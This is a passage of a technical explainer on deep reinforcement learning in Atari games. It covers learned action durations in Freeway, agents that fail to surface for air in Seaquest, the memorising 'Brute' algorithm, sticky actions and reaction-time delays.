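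Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021) report in *TempoRL* that the best possible score is 34. That is one crossing every four seconds, or every 60 decisions at the usual 15 decisions a second. They also found that an agent that goes up almost constantly scores about 25. The last nine points therefore depend on the few moments when going up is wrong.

### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a car is approaching. If the chicken crosses now, the car hits it with probability p, which costs d decisions. If the chicken waits k decisions, the car passes and the way is clear. Let V be the return the agent can expect from a clear road. A delay pushes back every later crossing by the same amount, so a delay of n decisions multiplies V by γ<sup>n</sup> (ignoring the end of the game). The two choices are worth

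$$Q(\text{wait}) = \gamma^k V, \qquad Q(\text{cross}) = (1-p)V + p\,\gamma^d V$$

and waiting is better when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^d}$$

If γ is 0.99, waiting takes 5 decisions (a third of a second) and a collision delays the chicken by 40 decisions (2.7 seconds), the threshold is 0.049/0.331, or about 0.15. The agent should wait if the risk of a collision is above 15 per cent. V cancels out, so the threshold is the same wherever the chicken is on the road.

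A player who wanted only the most crossings by the end of the game should minimise the average time lost, which means waiting whenever p is above k/d, or 12.5 per cent. Discounting makes the agent slightly bolder than that player because it reduces the value lost to long delays. The collision lasts eight times as long as the wait but loses the agent only 6.8 times as much value.

The traffic is very regular, so a perfect observer could usually tell whether a car would hit the chicken. For a learning agent, p also reflects what it can't yet judge from the picture. If its network treats two screens as the same, and crossing ends in a collision on only one of them, p is 50 per cent for both.

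### Why single steps are hard to learn from

The calculation compares a whole wait with a whole collision. An agent that chooses again at every step compares much smaller losses, because a needless wait delays it by only one step.

Suppose the road is clear, the chicken is 30 decisions from the far side, and each later crossing takes 60. Then

$$V = \frac{0.99^{30}}{1-0.99^{60}} \approx 1.63$$

Going up is worth 1.63, and waiting for one decision first is worth 1.62. The network has to detect a difference of 0.016.

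If the agent chose at every frame instead of every fourth frame, the gap between the two actions' values would be even smaller. With γ at 0.99 per frame, distant crossings count for less, V falls to 0.33 and the gap is 0.003. Raising γ to 0.9975, which keeps the discount per second the same, restores V to 1.63, but the gap is still only 0.004. The network's errors do not shrink with the time step, so they more often make it rank the worse action higher.

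Dangerous moments can be just as hard to recognise. Moving into a lane for one frame often does little harm, because the chicken can still step back. The values differ greatly only when the chicken can no longer avoid the car.

Exploration adds to the problem, because random actions seldom produce a long wait. A DQN agent that otherwise always goes up acts at random 10 per cent of the time, and a third of those random actions are to do nothing, so it waits in about one decision in 30. It would wait for five decisions in a row about once in 24 million attempts.

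### What repeating an action gains and costs

Holding each action for longer makes its effects easier to see. In the clear-road example, going up for ten decisions is worth 1.63, while waiting for ten is worth 1.48. The gap is 0.16, nearly ten times as large as for a single decision. Exploration also improves, because one random choice now produces a whole wait.

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same two reasons for repeating actions, and also cite the saving in computation. The drawbacks they name are that the agent can revise its choices less often and may miss useful observations in between. In Freeway, a chicken that takes 60 decisions to cross ten lanes passes through more than one lane in ten decisions. If it has committed to going up for all ten, it can't stop for a car in the next lane. If it has committed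 to waiting for ten and the car passes after five, it wastes the other five.

Hessel and colleagues tested how the number of steps an agent repeats each action affects its results in a small world, a ring of 11 squares. One action moves the agent forward and the other keeps it in place. The agent earns 100 points if it chooses to stay on the last square, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always moved three squares at a time would jump over the last square on its first lap and land on it only at the end of the second. When the repeat length was fixed, results depended heavily on the length chosen. An agent that learned how long to repeat each action, up to ten steps, did about as well as one with the best fixed length.

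### FiGAR: choosing an action and a duration

An early method, dynamic action repetition (DAR), let the agent choose between a short and a long hold for each button. Its designers, Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, then developed a more flexible method, Fine Grained Action Repetition (FiGAR), and tested it on 33 Atari games in *Learning to Repeat* (2017).

FiGAR adds a second policy to a policy-gradient agent. One policy chooses the action a, and the other chooses the number of steps x for which to repeat it, from 1 to 30. The agent then carries out the whole repeat before choosing again. In the Atari version, training increases

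$$\left[\log \pi_a(a \mid s) + \log \pi_x(x \mid s)\right] A(s,a,x)$$

where A measures how much better the result was than the agent normally gets from that position. If a long wait leads to a safe crossing, both "wait" and "long" become more likely on similar screens. Keeping the two choices separate also keeps the network small. Freeway needs 3 outputs for actions and 30 for durations, instead of one for each of the 90 combinations.

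Sharma and colleagues compared FiGAR with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), the same learning method without learned durations. In Freeway, FiGAR scored 33.14 and A3C scored 17.68. In one recorded sequence, the chicken was at the bottom of the screen, where pressing "down" has no effect. The agent pressed "down" until a car had passed, then went up in long stretches and narrowly avoided a red car.

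The comparison favours FiGAR in two ways. Both agents trained for 100 million decisions, but a FiGAR decision could cover up to 30 steps, so FiGAR probably played far more of the game. The A3C agent was also a weak baseline, scoring well below the 25 points that Biedenkapp and colleagues' agent later earned by moving up almost constantly.

It is also unclear how precisely FiGAR timed its moves. When the agent sampled durations from its learned probabilities in Freeway, they were spread fairly evenly between 1 and 30 steps. They averaged 14.6, close to the 15.5 expected from choosing uniformly at random. The agent may still have matched each duration to the traffic, since durations suited to individual screens could also be spread evenly over a whole game.

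Another test suggests that much of the benefit came during training. Sharma and colleagues discarded the trained agent's duration policy and let the agent choose a new action at every step. It still scored 30.60 in Freeway. Long repeats had apparently helped it learn which action to take, and using them during play added only two or three points. In Pong, the same change reduced the score from 20 to −21, so the Pong agent depended completely on its durations.

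Sharma and colleagues thought FiGAR did well in Freeway because the traffic is predictable. Once the agent has started repeating an action, it can't stop early if something unexpected happens. They called this a shortcoming and suggested adding an action that stops the repetition.

### TempoRL: a second value function for durations

FiGAR chooses the action and the duration independently, so its duration policy for a given screen has to suit both "up" and "wait", even if one calls for a long hold and the other for a short one. TempoRL, which Biedenkapp and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses the action first and then a duration for that action.

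Alongside the ordinary action values Q(s, a), it learns a second function, Q(s, j | a), which estimates the value of holding action a for j decisions and then playing as well as possible. After a hold, the program updates this second function:

$$Q(s_t,j \mid a) \leftarrow Q(s_t,j \mid a) + \eta\left[\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^j \max_{a'}Q(s_{t+j},a') - Q(s_t,j \mid a)\right]$$

The estimate adds the rewards earned during the hold to the value of the screen where the hold ends, which comes from the ordinary action values. It therefore assumes that the agent holds an action once and then chooses again at every decision. Biedenkapp and colleagues designed it this way to avoid overestimating the value of several holds in a row.

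The program also learns from the shorter holds contained in each long one. If the chicken waits for ten decisions, the record includes ten waits of one decision, nine waits of two, and so on, which makes 55 examples.

TempoRL still picks its action from the ordinary values, so the values of "up" and "wait" can be as close as before. But the second function limits the damage from a wrong choice. If the agent chooses "wait" on a clear road, waiting for one decision is worth 0.99V and waiting for ten is worth 0.90V, so it should choose the short wait and soon get another chance to go up. If it goes up towards a busy lane, holding "up" long enough to cause a collision should likewise get a lower value than holding it briefly.

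On Freeway, Biedenkapp and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million frames and averaged the scores over 15 training runs. TempoRL could hold an action for up to ten decisions, or two-thirds of a second. A DQN agent without learned durations scored about 25, because it moved up nearly all the time and did not learn to avoid cars. DAR learned faster, but its score also levelled off at 25. TempoRL came close to the maximum of 34.

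The paper plots TempoRL's decisions in Freeway but gives no number for how many it saved. In its discussion of Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, where TempoRL and DQN reached the same final score, it reports that a trained TempoRL agent made roughly 33 per cent fewer decisions. The learning update does not reward the agent for deciding less often. If a car will pass in five steps, choosing to wait for one step has the same value as choosing to wait for five, because the agent can choose to wait again. In a small grid world, Biedenkapp and colleagues saw the number of decisions rise again late in training, because several durations had reached the same value and the program picked among them at random.

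They also tested whether TempoRL's advantage came only from better exploration. In a larger grid world, they compared it with an agent that explored by repeating random actions for long stretches but did not learn how long to repeat an action. TempoRL reached the goal reliably after about 30 episodes, while the other agent did not and needed twice as many steps on average.

Holding an action for many steps works less well in some tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, where repeating an action can easily overshoot the balance point. The ordinary agent scored 0.92 on a measure of learning performance where values closer to 1 are better. TempoRL scored 0.89 when it could hold an action for at most two steps and 0.88 when it could hold one for up to 20. FiGAR's score fell from 0.76 to 0.24 when its limit rose from two steps to 20, though Biedenkapp and colleagues had to write their own version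 of FiGAR because the original code was not public.

Agents don't need learned durations to play Freeway well if they train for long enough. In the study by Blüml and colleagues, where agents trained for 200 million frames with a fixed frame skip, M-DQN scored 34, and IMPALA and i-DQN scored 33. TempoRL's advantage in Freeway was coming close to these scores with a twentieth of the training.

### Later methods

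Newer methods address weaknesses of FiGAR and TempoRL. *Select before Act* (2025), a paper on tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, compares its method with several of them. TAAC (2021) decides at every step whether to repeat the previous action, so it can react in the middle of a repeat. UTE (2024) extends TempoRL by accounting for the agent's uncertainty about the value of a repeated action.

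*Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a contextual bandit to choose how long each action lasts. A contextual bandit is a simpler kind of learner that picks an option to suit the current situation and learns from the resulting reward.

In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents in the fighting game Street Fighter II to choose both an action and its duration. These agents performed about as well as those with a well-chosen fixed frame skip, but learned durations did not make them robust. The method made it easier to learn a degenerate strategy of repeating the same action, to which the game's scripted opponents seemed vulnerable.

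### When the cars stand still

Stopping the traffic should make Freeway trivial, since a player can hold "up" the whole time. Blüml and colleagues tested this change along with other altered Atari games. The table shows the scores of agents trained only on normal traffic. It also includes a second version with stopped cars, named "edge", in which the cars presumably stand at the edge of the screen.

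| Player | Normal traffic | Cars stopped | Cars stopped, "edge" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 7.6 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| People | 17.7 | 35.8 | not tested |

Four of the six agents hardly ever crossed a road on which nothing moved. People, who knew about the change beforehand, doubled their score.

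An agent that had learned only to go up would have done very well here. The agents that scored 33 or 34 in normal traffic must have learned something about avoiding cars, and what they learned may have stopped them. In the original game, the lanes have a fixed order of speeds, so a car's position predicts well when it will reach the chicken. An agent could learn to wait whenever a car is just short of its path, without checking whether the car is moving. During training, the car always drove on and the wait ended. If the car never moved, such an agent would wait until the time ran out.

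In the "edge" version, C51, PPO and M-DQN crossed 34 to 40 times, which fits this explanation. Stationary cars alone did not stop them, so the cars' position evidently mattered. IMPALA did the opposite, scoring 35 in the first version and only 11 in the "edge" version, which does not fit the explanation.

The agents may also have failed because the screens looked unfamiliar. When Blüml and colleagues kept the traffic moving but coloured every car black, all six agents lost points, from 5 for IMPALA to 17 for DQN. The black cars were no harder to avoid, so the agents had learned to rely partly on the cars' appearance. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributed to the failures with stopped cars.

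Either way, as in Pong, the reward gave the agents no incentive to learn a more general rule. Blüml and colleagues did not test FiGAR or TempoRL, so it is unknown whether agents that learn how long to repeat an action would handle stopped traffic better.

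## Seaquest: failing to surface for air in time

In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines for points, and picks up divers. The oxygen tank empties at a constant rate, and the submarine has to surface before it runs out. Surfacing means giving up several seconds of scoring to prevent a later loss, whereas a wait in Freeway takes a fraction of a second. Agents that learn from the score often fail to surface in time.

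The documentation of Gym, a collection of games and other tasks for training agents, gives the rules of Seaquest. The player starts with one submarine and three in reserve, and gets another for every 10,000 points. A submarine blows up if it touches anything except a diver, or if its oxygen runs out. A player who surfaces with one to five divers loses one of them, and a player who surfaces with none loses the submarine, so an agent that is low on air needs to have found a diver already. Divers earn points only when the submarine brings six of them to the surface. Losing a submarine does not lower the score.

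### Agents that never came up

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a network and shift its weights towards the copies that score best. They compared a basic version from the 1970s with a newer one from OpenAI. They trained agents with each version three times per game, and each trained agent then played its game 30 times. The table gives each run's average Seaquest score, from best to worst, after the equivalent of about one hour and five hours of training on 800 processors.

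| Version | After 1 hour | After 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 1,006; 898; 887 | 1,424; 1,040; 960 |
| Basic | 1,307; 1,188; 1,171 | 2,850; 1,203; 947 |

In most runs the agent dived to the bottom, shot left and right, hit an enemy now and then, and soon died for lack of air. Two of OpenAI's runs ended with agents that got exactly the same score in all 30 test games, 1,040 for one and 960 for the other, so they were probably repeating a fixed routine. The agent that reached 2,850 may have learned a better strategy. The other five runs ended with scores between 947 and 1,424, while the expert human in DeepMind's 2013 paper scored 28,010.

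Conti, Madhavan and colleagues had already seen the same behaviour in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their agents went to the bottom, shot fish and never came up. The median score of five runs was 960, or 240 points for each of the four submarines.

### Why the routine is a local optimum

Evolution strategies count the score of the whole game without discounting. A perfect learner would therefore surface, since each refill lets it keep shooting for another tank of air. These agents were stuck at a local optimum because an agent that rises only partway gets no air and scores lower than one that stays down.

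A small change to the network might make the submarine drift upwards a little more as its oxygen falls. The submarine would then leave the enemies it was shooting, score fewer points, and still run out of oxygen before reaching the surface. The change helps only if the submarine gets all the way up with a diver aboard. An agent that surfaces by chance without a diver loses a submarine, so its early experience may even teach it to stay down.

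Conti and colleagues tried rewarding agents for behaving differently from earlier ones. They recorded the 128 bytes of the console's memory at every step of a game and measured novelty as the average distance to the most similar games on record. The network's input was still only the screen. Agents rewarded only for novelty came up for air in all five runs, but they shot poorly and their median score was only 1,044.5. Giving novelty and score equal weight raised the median to 2,329.7. Part of this success may come from adding up the distances over all steps. Longer games therefore tended to count as more novel, and an agent that refills its tank plays longer.

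### How much a distant explosion counts

Agents that learn action values have a different problem, because they discount future rewards. With γ = 0.99, a loss one minute (900 decisions) away is weighted by only 0.99<sup>900</sup>, or about 0.0001.

Suppose the agent normally scores once every 30 decisions, or two seconds, and clipping turns each score into 1. The value of carrying on is then

$$V = \frac{\gamma^{30}}{1-\gamma^{30}} \approx 2.84$$

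If training treats an explosion as the end of the episode, the agent loses all of this when it suffocates. A minute beforehand, the loss lowers its estimated return by 0.0003, far too little for a network to detect. Ten seconds beforehand, the loss lowers it by 0.63, and three seconds beforehand, by 1.81.

The agent doesn't need the early warning, though. It can go on shooting until it has just enough air for the ascent, and by then the explosion is close. Suppose it has three seconds of air left, the ascent takes three seconds and refilling takes another three. If it stays, it scores once more and dies. If it surfaces, it returns to normal play after 90 decisions:

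$$Q(\text{stay}) = \gamma^{30}, \qquad Q(\text{surface}) = \gamma^{90}\,V$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying underwater is worth 0.74 and surfacing is worth 1.15, so a perfect learner surfaces. With γ = 0.95, V falls to 0.27, which makes staying worth 0.21 and surfacing only 0.003, so a perfect learner stays underwater until it runs out of air.

The way training treats lost lives can also make staying underwater better than surfacing. Suppose an explosion does not end the training episode, and a new submarine is ready three seconds later. The agent that stayed gets its extra point and returns to normal play as soon as the one that surfaced. With γ = 0.99, staying is now worth 0.74 + 1.15 = 1.89. As long as there are submarines in reserve, running out of air is better than surfacing, because the next submarine comes with a full tank.

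### How the warning travels back

When training treats an explosion as the end of the episode, Q-learning can lower its estimates for the screens leading up to it, just as it raises them for the screens leading up to a hit. The estimates fall towards 0 first for a screen with an empty oxygen tank, then for earlier screens, one decision further back at a time.

This alone does not teach the agent to go up. If it has never refilled its tank, every action it has tried at low oxygen ended in an explosion, so the estimated values of all those actions fall together. The network then predicts the explosion but does not favour any action that would avoid it. The replay memory must also contain refills. Going up from just below the surface then gets a high value, going up from one step lower gets 0.99 times that value, and so on. At 25 decisions below the surface, going up still has 78 per cent of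 the value of a refill.

Q-learning can combine parts of an ascent from different games, such as a climb from the bottom to the middle in one and from the middle to the surface in another. An evolution strategy needs a single network that makes the whole ascent in one game. This may help explain why DQN scored 4,163 in the comparison by Conti and colleagues, against 960 for plain evolution strategies.

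The agent still has to experience each part of the climb with the tank low and a diver aboard. As with long waits in Freeway, random presses almost never produce a long climb. A third of Seaquest's 18 actions move the submarine up, so a DQN agent that acts randomly a tenth of the time and otherwise stays at the bottom makes 20 upward moves in a row about once in 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> attempts. Most of its upward moves therefore have to come from chasing enemies at different depths.

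Holding each action for longer helps here too. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) cites experiments by Braylan and colleagues in which Seaquest agents did best with a frame skip of 180, which holds each action for three seconds. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) also found that skips of 8 and 30 improved Seaquest results, for an agent that read the console's memory. With a long skip, one decision to move up may cover much of the ascent. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that skipping frames shortens the effective horizon. With a skip of 180, a minute contains 20 decisions, and a loss at the end of it keeps 82 per cent of its weight. A skip of 30 was disastrous in Breakout, though.

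### Generating the screens an agent values

You can't tell from a score of a few thousand points whether an agent tracks its oxygen. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) looked for such weaknesses by generating screens to which a trained agent assigns unusually high or low values.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 frames of the agent's play and trained a second network, the generator, to compress each frame into 100 numbers and rebuild it. Small objects such as the ball in Pong tend to vanish when frames are compressed, so they gave more weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's choice. They also trained the generator so that the agent responded to a rebuilt frame as it did to the original. As a check, they let the agent play from rebuilt frames. It scored 14 in Pong, the same as with real frames, but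 its score in Q\*bert fell from 64 to 31.

The program then searches for a list of numbers x that minimises

$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

Here g(x) is the generated screen and π(g(x)) is the agent's output for it. R, weighted by α, keeps x within the range the generator was trained on. T is the quantity the researcher chooses to minimize. To find screens where the agent assigns a high value to "left", the researcher sets T to minus that value.

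Rupprecht and colleagues studied a Seaquest agent trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN. They took each action in turn and looked at screens where the agent gave that action a high value. For every action, many of these screens showed a nearly empty air tank. Going up is the only sensible action on such a screen, so the agent should not have given high values to the others. The researchers then watched the agent play several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

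The games are stronger evidence than the generated screens, because an agent that often runs out of air gives the generator many low-oxygen frames, and the generator might then produce such screens whatever the agent values. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. But they trained it with a discount factor of 0.95, and in the calculation above, a perfect learner with that setting also stays down and shoots. The agent's failure to surface may therefore be due to the discount factor as much as to the learning.

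They also examined an agent trained with ACKTR, a policy-gradient method, and searched for screens that could lead to either a very good or a very bad result. The screens they found showed low oxygen or nearby enemies, so this agent's network did seem to treat low oxygen as critical.

### Pretraining with logical rules

Before the agent starts learning from the score, people can also teach it to surface. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that standard agents tend to collect easy points. In Seaquest they shoot until the air runs out, and in Kangaroo they punch until the time runs out.

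Their method first trains a separate PPO network for each skill, such as getting air, fetching a diver or shooting. Each skill has its own reward and altered version of the game. For getting air, the researchers removed the underwater enemies, kept one diver permanently aboard, and gave a reward of 1.5 at the surface. The agent then uses hand-written logical rules to choose among the skills. One rule selects "get air" if the oxygen is low, the submarine carries at least one diver, and it is not below an enemy.

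A new network learns alongside these rules. At each step the program mixes two sets of action probabilities:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_L(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_N(a \mid s)$$

π<sub>L</sub> comes from the rules and skills, π<sub>N</sub> comes from the new network, and β depends on the situation. In Seaquest the rules have more say when oxygen is low, for example. The new network therefore learns from games in which the submarine does surface. In the second stage, the researchers remove the rules and skills and train the network alone on the ordinary game. The finished agent needs only the screen images.

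| Agent | Seaquest | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without rules | 3,247 | 14,592 |
| Rules and skills only | 1,186 | 1,701 |
| Rules and new network together | 2,812 | 5,148 |
| New network alone, after first stage | 1,802 | 2,754 |
| New network alone, after second stage | 4,759 | 131,842 |

The benefit is clearest in Kangaroo. Ordinary PPO, DQN and C51 agents scored about 14,000 points there without reaching the second floor. The agent that combined rules with a network always reached the second floor, and reached the fourth in half the tests. It scored less than PPO at that stage, but after further training the network scored nine times as much. Punching monkeys was a local optimum, and the rules kept the agent climbing during the period when climbing scored less.

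In Seaquest the gain is less certain. PPO, DQN and C51 networks scored lower after the first stage alone than after ordinary training. An ordinary C51 agent scored 4,381, not far below the final agent's 4,759. The final agent also had an extra round of training, which may explain part of its lead over PPO. Ye and colleagues did not count how often it ran out of air.

The method also needs a lot of outside knowledge. Experts chose the skills, their rewards and the changes to the game. For Seaquest, the researchers wrote seven rules for choosing skills and four for setting the mix. During the first stage, a program also supplied the positions of the objects on the screen. People had built the need for air into the training, so the agent did not have to discover it.

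Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, reduced the expert work by having a language model, GPT-4o, draft the skills, rewards and rules from the game's manual, though they still had to correct thresholds and priorities. Their agent keeps its rules during play, and the first rule is to surface when oxygen is low or when it has all six divers.

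All agents in this study received lists of objects instead of images, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. The fixed-rule agent scored 2,229 and collected 12.4 divers per game on average. PPO scored 915 with 6.7 divers, and PQN, a variant of DQN, scored 1,361 with 4.8. The researchers then removed all enemies without retraining the agents. The fixed-rule agent's score rose to 9,417. PPO and PQN still picked up four or five divers per game but scored 0, which means they never brought six to the surface.

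Emunds and colleagues also trained single PQN networks on combinations of the rewards for shooting, rescuing and surfacing. These networks learned individual skills, including surfacing, but not when to switch between them, and their game scores stayed low.

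## Replaying memorised timing in a game without randomness

In the original Arcade Learning Environment, every run of a game began in the same state, and the same button presses always produced the same game. The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the software included extra code to guarantee a single starting state.

In a game without randomness, an agent can hit a ball without seeing it. If pressing "up" at the 212th decision once returned the ball, it will return the ball in every game that begins with the same 211 presses. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a list of presses and replaying it. Such an agent doesn't need to look at the picture, whereas even the Pong agents that followed their opponent's predictable paddle did. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent is responding to the picture or replaying a list.

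In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) used the Brute, an algorithm that plays by memorising, to demonstrate the problem. They proposed sticky actions as a remedy.

### How the Brute finds its list of presses

The Brute keeps a tree of every game it has played. The root is the start of the game, and each branch is a button press. Each node stands for the history of presses and screens that led to it. Without randomness, the same presses always lead to the same screens, so the presses alone identify the node, and the program never interprets the screens.

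The result of a press never varies, so the Brute needs to try it only once. It then estimates the value of pressing a after history h as

$$\hat q(h,a) = r(h,a) + \max_b \hat q(h',b)$$

where r is the reward for the press and h′ is the history that follows. A press that the Brute has never tried at that point counts as −∞. This is the Bellman equation without discounting, and with a table in place of a neural network. The estimate is the highest score that the Brute has found from that point on. After each game, the program works back from the last press to the first and updates the values along that path.

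Suppose the best game so far earned 80 points in its first 499 presses and 120 from the 500th press on. In the next game, the Brute repeats the first 499 presses, then makes a different 500th press at random, starting a new branch that earns 150 points. The new 500th press has a value of 150 and the old one 120, so the next game follows the new branch and scores 230.

The Brute rarely leaves its best path. After a thousand visits to a node, the chance of a random press there is about 0.07 per cent, or two or three random presses in a full-length game of 3,600 decisions. On a new branch, every option has a value of −∞, so it presses buttons at random until the game ends. It improves only when this random play leads to a higher score than its previous best.

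### Sticky actions

If the agent has chosen action a<sub>t</sub> for frame t, an emulator with sticky actions executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

where A<sub>t−1</sub> is the action it executed on the frame before. The emulator makes this draw on every frame, including the frames that the agent skips. A new action therefore starts on time in 75 per cent of cases, one frame late in 19 per cent and two frames late in 5 per cent. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds.

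Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning agents, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, on five games. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST learns action values from hand-designed features that describe coloured blobs and their relative positions. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and the table gives its average score over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ) | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
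|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute beat both learning agents in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison with a different test procedure, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The Brute did badly in Freeway, although holding "up" would have scored about 25 points. Random presses rarely get the chicken across the road, so the Brute had almost no successful branches to build on.

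Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by 62 per cent in Beam Rider and by between 87 and 100 per cent in the other games. A press that starts a frame late usually leads to a slightly different screen, which has no node in the tree. Machado and colleagues had adapted the Brute to record how often each result followed a press, but there are too many possible results. They used a frame skip of five, so a new action can start on any of five frames or not at all. Ten changes of action can therefore produce up to 6<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, different histories.

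DQN lost at most 11 per cent of its score and Sarsa(λ) at most 19 per cent. But each agent had trained under the conditions in which it was scored, so the table shows that DQN can learn to cope with sticky actions, but not whether a DQN agent trained without them would have coped.

In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone ran a more direct test, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, using neural networks evolved on 61 Atari games. Networks that had evolved without randomness scored much lower when as few as one action in 200 was random. Networks that had evolved with some randomness scored lower in the unaltered games but were much more robust.

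Sticky actions also make some games harder for agents that do watch the screen. Machado and colleagues compared their results on 60 games with earlier published scores and saw lower scores for DQN and Sarsa(λ) only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Breakout and Pong require the player to hit a ball at the right moment. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software package for training such agents, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

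### Which policies survive

Suppose a jump succeeds only if it starts on one exact frame. With sticky actions, a press on that frame works 75 per cent of the time. The chance of making ten such jumps in a row is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 per cent. A memorised sequence with hundreds of button changes has practically no chance of playing out as recorded.

If a late jump only leaves the player standing on the near side, an agent that responds to the screen can wait for the next opportunity. It needs 1.33 attempts per jump on average, or about 13 attempts for all ten. The replaying agent doesn't respond to the failure, so it makes the presses for the second jump while the player is still standing in front of the first.

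If a late jump is fatal, even a perfect agent gets through all ten jumps only 6 per cent of the time. But it may be able to choose a safer route. If each jump on that route works on any of four consecutive frames, the agent can press the button on the first frame and hold it. Each jump succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25<sup>4</sup>, or 99.6 per cent, and ten in a row succeed 96 per cent of the time. Training with sticky actions therefore rewards policies that leave a margin for error.

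Sticky actions also don't hurt some policies that ignore the screen. An agent that holds "up" throughout Freeway loses nothing, because any repeated action is also "up". A good score with sticky actions is evidence that the agent doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of exact timings, but it doesn't prove that the agent watches the traffic.

### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had already tried several other methods of adding randomness. For example, Mnih and colleagues started each test game with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. The rest of the game was still deterministic, so an agent could memorise 31 lists of actions instead of one. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

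Nair and colleagues started games at positions sampled from a person's play. These starts test an agent in more varied situations, but play after the start is still deterministic. The starts also make scores hard to compare, since an agent that starts late in a Pong match can't win 21 points. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with either kind of random start.

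Replacing a small share of the agent's actions with random ones affects the whole game, but it can cause accidents that the agent cannot prevent. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, the player can lose a life from one random hop at the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can reduce this risk by choosing "do nothing" before it lands at the edge, because the emulator will then probably stop the previous movement in time.

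The Gym collection used random frame skips, which make each action last for a random number of frames. The agent can't react to anything during those frames, and the discount for each decision becomes random. A new action also takes effect at once, so the agent still has perfect reaction time. Sticky actions instead make it uncertain when an action starts. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) compares this uncertainty with human play, since a person can't reliably press a button on a particular frame.

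Researchers do not always use sticky actions. *First return, then explore* (2020) used them together with idle starts, in case idle starts posed additional difficulties. But the game programmer John Carmack pointed out in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that results on the Atari 100k test still come from games without sticky actions.

### Playing with a human reaction time

People react much more slowly than an agent with sticky actions. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) put the average human reaction time to a visual stimulus at about 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames. They slowed their agents down by holding actions in a queue, so that each action took effect a fixed number of decisions after the agent chose it. The agent's input included the actions still in the queue.

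IMPALA agents were trained on six Atari games for 200 million frames, with delays of zero to five decisions, or up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays clearly lowered the scores in five of the games. The results for the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man, were mixed.

An agent whose actions are delayed has to choose each action for a screen it has not seen yet. By the time the action takes effect, the ball has moved and the actions already in the queue have moved the player. With 18 possible actions and a queue of five, each screen can come with about 1.9 million different queues.

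Delay also separates actions from their rewards, which makes credit assignment harder. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) suggests this was probably the main reason its agents got worse at Melee, a fast fighting game, as the delay increased. They still played fairly well with a delay of two or four frames, but their performance fell sharply at around six to ten.

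In a game without randomness, delay need not cost anything. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, proved that in the worst case the unavoidable loss per decision grows at least in proportion to

$$1 - p^{\,n}$$

In this expression, n is the number of steps the game advances while the agent is deciding, and p is the probability of the most likely next state at the game's least predictable point. In a deterministic game, p is 1 and the loss is zero, because an agent that knows the rules and its queued actions can predict what will happen. For a delay of ten steps, the expression is about 0.10 when p is 0.99 and 0.65 when p is 0.9. Atari games have little randomness unless researchers add it, so the lower scores in Firoiu and colleagues' experiment probably came mostly from what the agents failed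 to learn.

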